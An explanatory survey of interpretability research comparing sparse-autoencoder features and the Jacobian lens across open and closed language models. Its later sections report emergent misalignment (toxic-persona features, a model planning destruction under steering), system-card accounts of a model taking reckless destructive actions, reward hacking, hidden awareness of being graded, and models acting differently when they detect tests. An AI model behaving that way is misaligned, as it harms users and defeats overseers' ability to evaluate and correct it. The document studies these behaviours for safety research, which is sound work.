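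In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared models using mostly public dictionaries, including Gemma Scope. They ran the same text through two models and recorded how strongly each feature activated on every token. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most closely with its own. The method requires models that split text into the same tokens.

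Many of these pairs were poor, since a feature gets a partner even if the other dictionary has no similar feature. The researchers dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features shared a partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs.

They then tested whether the remaining features had the same arrangement in both models. One test, representational similarity analysis (RSA), measures the distance between every two features in the same model:

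$$D_{ij} = \lVert \mathbf{d}_i - \mathbf{d}_j \rVert$$

It then checks whether the two models rank these distances in the same order. If three features are 3, 4 and 5 apart in one model and 6, 8 and 10 apart in the other, the RSA score is a perfect 1. The other test, SVCCA, reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions and measures how well linear combinations of those dimensions line up between the models. It is less strict because it allows one space to be stretched as well as rotated.

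For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both are far above chance, but the low RSA score means that the distances between features agree only loosely across the two models. Middle layers matched best, and the first layer showed no meaningful similarity in any pair of models.

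Features for related concepts sometimes matched particularly well. In two small Pythia models, 24 emotion features had an SVCCA score of 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings. But the country features in two Gemma models scored 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Two models can represent the same concepts but arrange them differently. In some comparisons, paired features had an average correlation of about 0.6 but scored only 0.03 on SVCCA, which measures how similarly the features are arranged.

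The method also provides little evidence about rare features. Lan and colleagues used 22,500 tokens for the Gemma comparisons. Neuronpedia's cat feature, active on one token in 565, would be active on about 40 of those tokens. A feature active on one token in a million would have about a 2% chance of appearing at all.

### Translating features with a linear map

If two models arrange their features similarly, a simple map might translate one model's activations into the other's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned such maps between smaller and larger models from the same family:

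$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{large}} \approx \mathbf{P}_{\uparrow}\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{small}} + \mathbf{b}_{\uparrow}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{small}} \approx \mathbf{P}_{\downarrow}\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{large}} + \mathbf{b}_{\downarrow}$$

They trained the two maps together on the same text, with a penalty when one failed to undo the other. They tested the maps by running the first layers of one model, translating the resulting activation with a map, and finishing the computation in the other model. The table gives the resulting loss.

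| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Start in small, finish in large | Start in large, finish in small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

For GPT-2, starting in the small model and finishing in the large one worked about as well as using the small model alone, but for Gemma, the newest and largest pair, it worked much worse than using either model alone.

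The same maps can move a dictionary. An activation from the large model goes down to the small model's space, through the small dictionary, and back up. These steps combine into an ordinary SAE for the large model, with new weights:

$$\mathbf{W}'_{enc} = \mathbf{W}_{enc}\,\mathbf{P}_{\downarrow}, \qquad \mathbf{W}'_{dec} = \mathbf{P}_{\uparrow}\,\mathbf{W}_{dec}$$

Without further training, the dictionaries moved from Gemma 2 2B to 9B had an FVU of 0.21 to 0.42, which was better than random but worse than dictionaries trained on 9B. They did worse partly because a moved dictionary can use at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions.

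Moved dictionaries worked better as a starting point for further training. On Pythia 160M, a dictionary that started from the small model's features needed 30–50% less compute than one trained from scratch to explain about 90% of the variance. This comparison assumes the activations are already stored, so it leaves out the compute needed to run the model.

Some features transferred better than others. Chen and colleagues separated structural features from semantic ones by having another model change a sentence's subject but keep its form. Structural features stayed active after the change, while semantic ones didn't. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. Steering directions for a reply's language also transferred well between the Gemma models for some languages and poorly for others, with better results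 for more common languages.

There was some evidence that the models share mechanisms. One GPT-2 Small feature makes a later attention head attend more to the start token, which in effect switches the head off. When transferred to GPT-2 Medium, the feature could do the same, but it also had the opposite effect on attention.

### Features found in only one model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different developers. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features because each feature has to help rebuild both models' activations, so the researchers reserved some features for each model. In an artificial test with known concepts, this method found more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but it usually also produced more false positives.

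In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, Qwen had a feature that controlled censorship and alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Llama had one for claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with these features changed the models' behaviour as expected.

To test whether such features were exclusive to one model, the researchers translated them with a separate linear map, steered both models, and had a judge model compare the effects. The reserved features were more likely to fail this transfer than those of an ordinary crosscoder. A failure could also mean the map was inaccurate or the other model represents the concept differently.

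Other safety-relevant directions did transfer between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction for sycophancy in Llama without using a dictionary, then translated it to Qwen through the crosscoder's shared features. The translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

### One set of features for several models

The newest work trains features for several models together. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) used four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so a feature's direction differs between models, but feature 500, for example, is meant to represent the same concept in all four. Training rewards features whose strengths in one model can be used to rebuild another model's activations. Because the models have different tokenizers, the researchers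 compared them only at points where each had read the same text.

The shared features explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. Researchers could also add a model later by training only its encoder and decoder. For the added models, the shared features explained 97–101% as much variance as a dedicated dictionary did. These models included a chat version of Llama and a model with a partly different architecture.

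Some of this agreement arises because the training directly encourages it. The labels are better evidence because the training didn't optimise them. Labels that clearly described a feature in at least one model also tended to fit the others, with an average clarity score of 0.85 out of 1. But only 17% of the features tested had such a label.

Evidence for shared mechanisms was weaker. Scores for how strongly each feature affected a model's output had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. Steering with the same feature pushed all the models towards the same concept, but Ognev and colleagues conclude that how each model uses the features is still partly specific to that model.

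*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates several models' activations into a common space and trains a single dictionary there. On matching inputs, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. This was also true of an OLMo model that wasn't used to train the dictionary.

### Do capable models converge?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) gives a reason to expect these similarities. It proposes that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a common model of the world, even if one network learns from text and another from images. If so, features might become easier to transfer between models as the models improve.

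Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that the evidence for convergence between text and images is much weaker than it seemed. The original test took 1,024 captioned images and found the ten nearest neighbours of each item, once using an image model and once using a language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$s_i = \frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

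When a test uses few items, an item's nearest neighbour may be only loosely related to it, so two models can agree because nothing closer is available. In one pair of models that Koepke and colleagues tested, the average agreement score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The models agreed on broad categories but arranged the details differently. Among newer language models, the earlier trend of rising agreement with image models did not continue on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, although it partly continued on two older language tests.

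This criticism matters less for moving dictionaries between language models. In the same study, six language models from different families arranged captions of images within a category in very similar ways, with RSA scores of 0.94–0.98. But these scores compare whole activations, so two models can score highly without having the same features or using them in the same way.

### Mixture-of-experts models

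Many large models now use a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many smaller MLP blocks, whereas a dense model uses its whole MLP block for every token. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) trained one small five-layer model of each kind on the same billion tokens and compared them with a crosscoder. The crosscoder classed 18,940 features as shared, 3,226 as exclusive to the dense model and 910 as exclusive to the mixture of experts.

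The number of features counted as shared is hard to interpret. In an earlier version, many of these features pointed in unrelated directions in the two models, which Chaudhari and colleagues took as a sign that the crosscoder was overestimating the overlap. But separately trained models don't necessarily use the same direction for a concept, so two features with unrelated directions could still represent the same one. The final version forced some features to have the same direction in both models, so their perfect similarity isn't evidence that the models share those concepts. Comparing which texts activate each feature would be a better test.

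Mixture-of-experts models may also store concepts differently from dense models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in mixture-of-experts models mix fewer unrelated concepts, especially when each token uses a smaller share of the experts. Both kinds of model could therefore represent the same concept but compute it with different neurons. If so, transcoders, which imitate MLP blocks, would be harder to transfer between them than dictionaries for the residual stream.

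### Larger models and rarer features

None of these dictionary comparisons includes a model larger than GPT-OSS-20B. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 140 times that size. Similarity between models of 2 and 9 billion parameters is weak evidence of similarity between models that differ so much more in size, especially since a larger model may have features that the smaller one lacks. Nearly all the comparisons use open-weight models, because researchers need both models' activations.

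Common linguistic features are the most likely to recur, since every language model has to handle lists, plurals and dates. Features for censorship or refusal depend more on what each developer chose to train. Features for hidden goals or deception may also be rare, and average scores can be high without them. Ognev and colleagues found some rare features that responded to the same text in all four models. They also searched for 13 kinds of concept reported in earlier research, and most candidate features failed their test for a clear match in every model.

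When a feature found in one model has no match in another, the cause is also hard to identify, because rare features often fail to recur even between two dictionaries trained on the same model. Researchers could test for this by training a second dictionary on the first model with a different random seed. If the feature appears in both of that model's dictionaries but not in several dictionaries for the other model, the models themselves probably differ.

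## Do findings from open models hold for closed frontier systems?

Broad findings about closed models often reappear in smaller open ones, and many of the same methods work on both, but there is much less reason to expect exact numbers to match. Most of these comparisons started with a discovery in a closed model. Outside researchers usually have to reason in the other direction, from an open model to a closed one they can't study. Only the developers of closed models can test that inference directly.

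### What has to carry over

Suppose a researcher finds that Gemma 2 has separate features for harm and refusal, and concludes that the newest Claude probably does too. The method carries over if Anthropic can apply it to Claude with a new sparse autoencoder trained on Claude's activations. The finding carries over only if Claude has the same kind of mechanism. A measurement, such as how much suppressing the harm features reduces refusal, carries over only if Claude also relies on that mechanism to the same extent and the two tests use comparable prompts and grading.

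The direction of the comparison matters too, because the share of a closed model's mechanisms that appear in an open model can differ from the chance that a mechanism in the open model exists in the closed one. Suppose researchers know of ten mechanisms in a closed model and find six of them, or 60%, in an open one. If the open model has 24 mechanisms and shares only those six, the chance that any one of its mechanisms exists in the closed model is 25%. If it has only those six, the chance is 100%. Most of the studies below estimate the first figure, and only roughly, because researchers choose which findings to look for.

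### Misaligned personas in GPT-4o and open models

The closed and open studies that match most closely are on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study done at OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o began suggesting bank robbery to people who needed money quickly after it was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance.

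They trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features and ran the original and misaligned models on 44 test questions. For each feature j, they measured how much its average strength had changed:

$$\Delta_j = \bar{f}_j^{\,\text{misaligned}} - \bar{f}_j^{\,\text{original}}$$

They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening these features made the original model misaligned, and suppressing them made the misaligned models behave better. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Most of the others involve sarcasm or fiction.

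Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that training it on bad advice strengthens the unpleasant ones. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so a model trained on bad car advice gets worse beyond that subject.

Andy Arditi and a colleague, Chen, were doing similar work in May 2025, before they learned of OpenAI's. Arditi and Chen, in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, used much smaller models and ranked the features differently. They took the average activation just before the model's reply, calculated how it changed after the bad training, and looked for features whose directions **d** pointed the same way:

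$$s_j = \cos\!\left(\mathbf{d}_j,\; \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\,\text{misaligned}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\,\text{original}}\right)$$

| | Wang and colleagues | Arditi and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o | Chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B |
| Features per dictionary | 2.1 million | 131,072 |
| Text for training the dictionary | Pretraining text only | About 70% pretraining text, 30% chats and 0.5% examples of bad code and medical advice |
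| Bad training data | Code and eight kinds of advice | Medical advice |
| Final selection | Ten features, by steering | Ten features per model, by hand, with help from labels and steering |

The features they found seem similar to those already described. One in Llama is active on jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and steering with it made the model plan widespread destruction. Others concern psychological manipulation and doing the opposite of what is normal. Qwen had features for sarcasm, fictional villains and cruelty. Removing the ten features at a single layer significantly reduced misalignment in each model but didn't eliminate it, and the answers stayed coherent.

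The result was fairly stable across repeated fine-tuning. In three runs with different seeds, the lists of the 200 most affected features had 145 in common for Llama and 158 for Qwen. All ten of the chosen Llama features were on all three lists, but only five of the Qwen ones were. All three runs used the same dictionaries, so they don't show whether retrained dictionaries would contain the same features.

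Wang and colleagues found that the change in GPT-4o's toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across the datasets they tested. In the open models, however, training on good medical advice also strengthened many of the suspicious features, though usually less than bad advice did. Arditi and Chen tentatively suggest that the chat models normally suppress these features and that any further training partly undoes this. A monitor that flagged a model whenever such a feature grew stronger might therefore work on GPT-4o but give false alarms on Llama.

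They also found that a Llama dictionary trained only on pretraining text revealed fewer of the relevant features than one also trained on chats. OpenAI used only pretraining text and still found the features. Its dictionary had 16 times as many features and was trained on about 200 times as many tokens, which may explain the difference.

Later work found another similarity. OpenAI reported in *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* that misaligned models also have weaker features for being a helpful assistant, and that strengthening some of these can restore good behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) saw the same fall in assistant features in four open-weight models, along with a rise in features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. When they steered an aligned model with a single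 feature, as many as 62% of its answers became misaligned. They also searched a million documents from an open pretraining corpus for text related to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Outsiders can't run the same search for GPT-4o because they don't have its training text.

The persona explanation seems to hold for several model families and for models far smaller than frontier models, so it is a reasonable first guess about a new closed model. However, Wang and colleagues describe their own case as relatively easy because they already knew about the bad behaviour, could measure it with a few questions, and were comparing models before and after a short period of training.

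Their most useful number for safety work is also the hardest to apply to other models. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Since this threshold differs threefold between two datasets for the same model, there is little reason to expect it to hold for a different model.

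### Circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and smaller models

In 2025, Anthropic used attribution graphs to study ten behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including multi-step reasoning, planning and declining to answer unfamiliar questions. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research then compared attempts to reproduce the work. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the findings reappeared in small open models.

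When Gemma 2 2B is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers partly in two steps, with "Texas" features becoming active first and then features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph of the model's computation also shows shortcuts that go straight from Dallas to Austin. Llama 3.2 1B has features for where a clause ends, and changing them changes how the model continues an ambiguous fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file".

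Lindsey and colleagues say the mechanisms in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. This limits what researchers can learn about frontier models from failing to find a mechanism in a small model, because a model that can't plan a poem, for example, has no planning circuit to find.

The successful replications are also limited by their use of similar tools. Other research suggests that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of inputs. Transcoders can break a smooth shape into such features because their training rewards accurate outputs, not preserving the shape. If Claude and Gemma both appear to use lookup tables, part of the agreement may come from the transcoders.

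Even technical advice doesn't always carry over between open models. Cross-layer transcoders did better than single-layer ones on both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but adding a direct linear connection to single-layer transcoders helped overall only on Llama.

### The Jacobian lens

The newest comparison involves the Jacobian lens, a method that doesn't need a dictionary. It lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed it at Anthropic and introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Most of their results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

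The lens is a refinement of the logit lens, which fails when the layers represent things differently. To correct for that, the Jacobian lens first measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, one for every pair of numbers in the two activations. The researchers averaged the tables over many tokens in 1,000 prompts:

$$\mathbf{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

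Here t is the token where the change happens and t′ is the same token or a later one. Multiplying an activation by **J** translates it into the final layer's terms, and the model's own output weights **W** then turn it into a score for each word:

$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(\mathbf{W}_U\,\text{norm}(\mathbf{J}_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

In a toy model whose activations have two numbers, the calculation might look like this, leaving out the normalisation:

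| Word | Average effect of the first number | Average effect of the second number | Score for the activation (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spider" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| "eight" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* gives an example from a Qwen model. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens lists "spiders" first among the words it finds inside the model.

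Averaging across prompts matters because a single prompt can give a word an unusual role. The average captures the activation's general tendency to bring up that word. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the lens favours, roughly, directions in which a small change grows as it passes through the layers and has a consistent effect across contexts. If this is right, researchers have some basis for predicting what the lens will find or miss in a model where nobody has tried it.

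In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens worked best in a band of middle layers, where it often listed concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they suppressed this part of the activations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. They compare this part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe holds a person's conscious thoughts, but the lens's practical uses don't depend on that comparison.

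In safety tests, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model seemed to recognise a staged scenario. Suppressing them sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens listed "secretly" and "trick".

The main limitation of the basic lens is that it can list only concepts that have a single token, whereas an SAE feature can stand for something that takes a sentence to describe. But the lens doesn't need labels, and it takes very little compute to make.

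### Tests of the lens on open models

Anthropic sent an early draft of its global workspace paper to Neel Nanda, who helped build Gemma Scope, and asked him for a public review. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes how Nanda and two junior researchers repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They averaged over only 25 prompts of 128 tokens each.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
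|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by swapping concepts | Weak but positive effect |
| Finding distinct bands of layers | Similar bands, less clearly separated |
| Telling the model to think about a concept | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared between languages, and typing errors | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Facts that take two steps | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
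| Planning in poetry, and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

In the two-step test, a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might first identify France and then Paris. If so, swapping France for another country in the middle layers should change the answer more reliably than swapping Paris, because the model hasn't reached Paris yet. This happened in Sonnet 4.5, but in Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the test questions were too easy and that France and Paris have closely related directions in Qwen. The failures on poetry and arithmetic could also be due to mistakes in the experiment or to Qwen being a weaker model.

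Nanda concludes that the core claims hold. This seems fair for the claim that readable intermediate concepts exist, but the evidence that Qwen uses them in multi-step reasoning is weaker. Hidden thinking would matter most for safety in that kind of reasoning.

The Qwen study also led to a rare example of a prediction about closed models based on an open one. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as one that means "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens when the model read puns, poems and other ambiguous text, and suppressing them made it worse at recognising the kind of text. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar concepts that the lens can't list because no single token names them. Anthropic could look for these concepts in Claude with a version of the lens that handles phrases.

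Other tests of the lens are more limited. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles both images and text. The difference between early and late layers was visible with a single prompt, and 100 prompts gave nearly the same result as 1,000. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines models that run the same layers repeatedly. It notes that the lens's failures can reveal something about a model's architecture, because the lens is derived from the model's own computation rather than from a separately trained decoder.

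*J-space, open models*, an informal set of experiments by Elie, compared the lens across several open models. An AI agent ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the text, and Elie, who isn't an expert in the field, doubts that all of the designs make sense. Two lenses fitted separately to one model had a similarity of about 0.997, while lenses for different models scored about 0.5 to 0.7. The experiments also show how easily results can depend on the setup. In one Qwen model, a change in the middle layers kept 56% of its effect 12 to 96 tokens later in 128-token texts, but only 26% in 4,096-token texts.

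The Jacobian lens did badly on the smallest models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, found that the logit lens predicted the next token better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The logit lens was also better at predicting later tokens, which the Jacobian lens is supposed to be good at. This is only weak evidence against the Jacobian lens, because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 and the experiment didn't test for unspoken intermediate concepts. But if Anthropic had tried the idea only on GPT-2, it might have dropped a method that later proved useful on Claude.

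### How developers use features before release

Developers of closed models can run all of these methods on their own models, and Anthropic now does so routinely. It reports the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) compares the model's internal representations during training. Anthropic also suppressed representations of being tested to see whether the model behaved differently in staged scenarios. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it used SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations).

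SAEs had a larger role in the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026). According to a third-party summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that most influenced its behaviour. These features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Another page of the summary, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during training and used features to monitor for deception, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating).

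In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability work indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. The model also didn't always say so when it was aware of being tested. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, the card's section on training reports that about 24% of episodes in coding tasks with a high risk of cheating involved hidden awareness of being graded. This awareness affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

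These examples are good evidence that the methods are practical on frontier models, but they don't show that SAEs in particular are necessary. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated auditor different tools, and by Nanda's account the Jacobian lens did moderately better than SAEs overall. The lens matched natural language autoencoders in some settings but was much worse at finding reward hacking and unwanted language switching. But Wang and colleagues say SAEs helped them make faster progress on emergent misalignment than simpler methods did.

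### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test how a closed model behaves once it is released, but they can't check the developer's claims about its features. A reader of the Mythos Preview card can't test the "guilt and shame" feature on a new sentence or train a second dictionary to see whether the feature recurs. These checks matter because feature labels can mislead, as they did for the Gemma Scope "deception" features that stayed inactive during most of a model's lies.

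A developer can invite outside testers, who give readers an independent opinion, but this doesn't let other researchers repeat an experiment. Anthropic says in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that test results from the research organisation METR were consistent with one of its risk assessments. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

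*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates how often the model recognises a test, and that many of the models Anthropic uses as evaluators come from the same family as the model under test. They may therefore share its blind spots. Feature-based evidence could help, but readers have to trust the developer's choice of which features to report.

### Why frontier systems might differ

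Frontier models differ in more than size from the open models that researchers usually study. *Behold Mythos!* points out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods of Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders therefore can't choose an open model with a similar design or work out which differences matter.

Long reasoning is also hard to study with attribution graphs, because each graph explains one token on one prompt, while an agent working on a software task may write 100,000 tokens. Lindsey and colleagues list longer texts as an open problem and don't know whether a few tokens would dominate the graph of a long text or the computation would be spread out. They suggest studying open reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. These resemble closed agents more than Gemma 2 does, though their training may differ.

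The effect of agent training is hard to predict. Encouragingly, small Qwen models kept most of the base model's features after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also found signs of their persona explanation in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" character. But they ran their SAE analysis only on GPT-4o, and they warn that studying models after longer training may require tools such as crosscoders.

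Larger models can also do more computation between one token and the next. Nanda notes that today's models have to write out much of their reasoning on hard tasks, which gives people a chance to monitor it. A more capable model could do more of the worrying steps without writing them out. Some future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and methods that translate activations into words might then stop working.

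Awareness of being tested may be the most important difference between open and frontier models for safety research. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. So far this awareness has had only modest effects on its behaviour. If a small open model rarely notices that it is being tested, researchers can treat its behaviour in a test as its normal behaviour, but the same experiment on a frontier model might mostly measure how it behaves when it detects a test.

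Features could help detect a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested, but the evidence is still mixed. Nanda finds it plausible that the Jacobian lens detects this awareness, but doubts some of the experiments that suppress it. Removing the direction for "fake" may only stop the model from writing the word, and being unable to write that a scenario is fake may itself change how the model acts.

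### How far behind the models with dictionaries are

The best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than the open models that have dictionaries. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate that the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

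Neuronpedia hosts dictionaries for recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, but few models with public dictionaries have more than about 35 billion parameters, an eightieth as many as Kimi K3. The larger ones are old, with Llama 3.3 70B released in December 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Much of the published research uses Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, both from the summer of 2024. So a typical SAE study uses a model released about two and a half years before today's frontier models, and the model is even further behind in capability because it was small even for its time.

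Most of this gap comes from a lack of dictionaries rather than a lack of open models. Anyone with enough hardware could train a dictionary for a Kimi model, but most university groups would struggle even to run the model.

The Jacobian lens has already narrowed the gap. Neuronpedia added lenses for ten more open models within days of the paper's release, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers one for a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. Nanda's team used only four prompts to make a rough lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. This took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, which would cost about $32 at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. They didn't check the lens carefully, but it shows that outsiders can start looking inside much larger models without waiting for a published dictionary.

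### Open models as test beds

Researchers developing a method may not need an open model that closely resembles a closed one. Developers have to fit a new dictionary or lens to each model anyway, so only the procedure needs to work across models. Open models are well suited to testing this because many people can try the procedure, plant a known secret or fault in a model, and publish everything needed to repeat the test.

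Research on open models has informed work on closed systems several times. The logit lens began as a way to study GPT-2, and Anthropic refined it for Claude. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in open models, which Wang and colleagues cite as one reason to expect that a few directions might explain misalignment in GPT-4o. Negative results can also carry over. Google DeepMind put less effort into basic SAE research partly because of its tests on Gemma 2 9B. After the Qwen replication, Nanda next plans to try the Jacobian lens in audits of Gemini.

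This argument is strong for finding bugs, estimating costs and ruling out methods that fail even under easy conditions, but weaker for deciding whether a method is safe to rely on. A lie detector that works on Llama 3.1 8B could fail on a model with knowledge of lie detectors, and the GPT-2 result shows that a useful method can also fail on too small a model.

Testing each method on several model sizes and families would help, because an effect that grows steadily from 2 billion to 400 billion parameters is a better guide to frontier models than a single result. Developers of closed models could test more directly whether findings carry over. Google DeepMind has the activations of both Gemma and Gemini, so it could take a list of published Gemma findings, test every one on Gemini, and report how many held. Outsiders could then judge how reliably they can infer from Gemma to Gemini, and the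 company could publish the result without releasing Gemini's weights or a dictionary.
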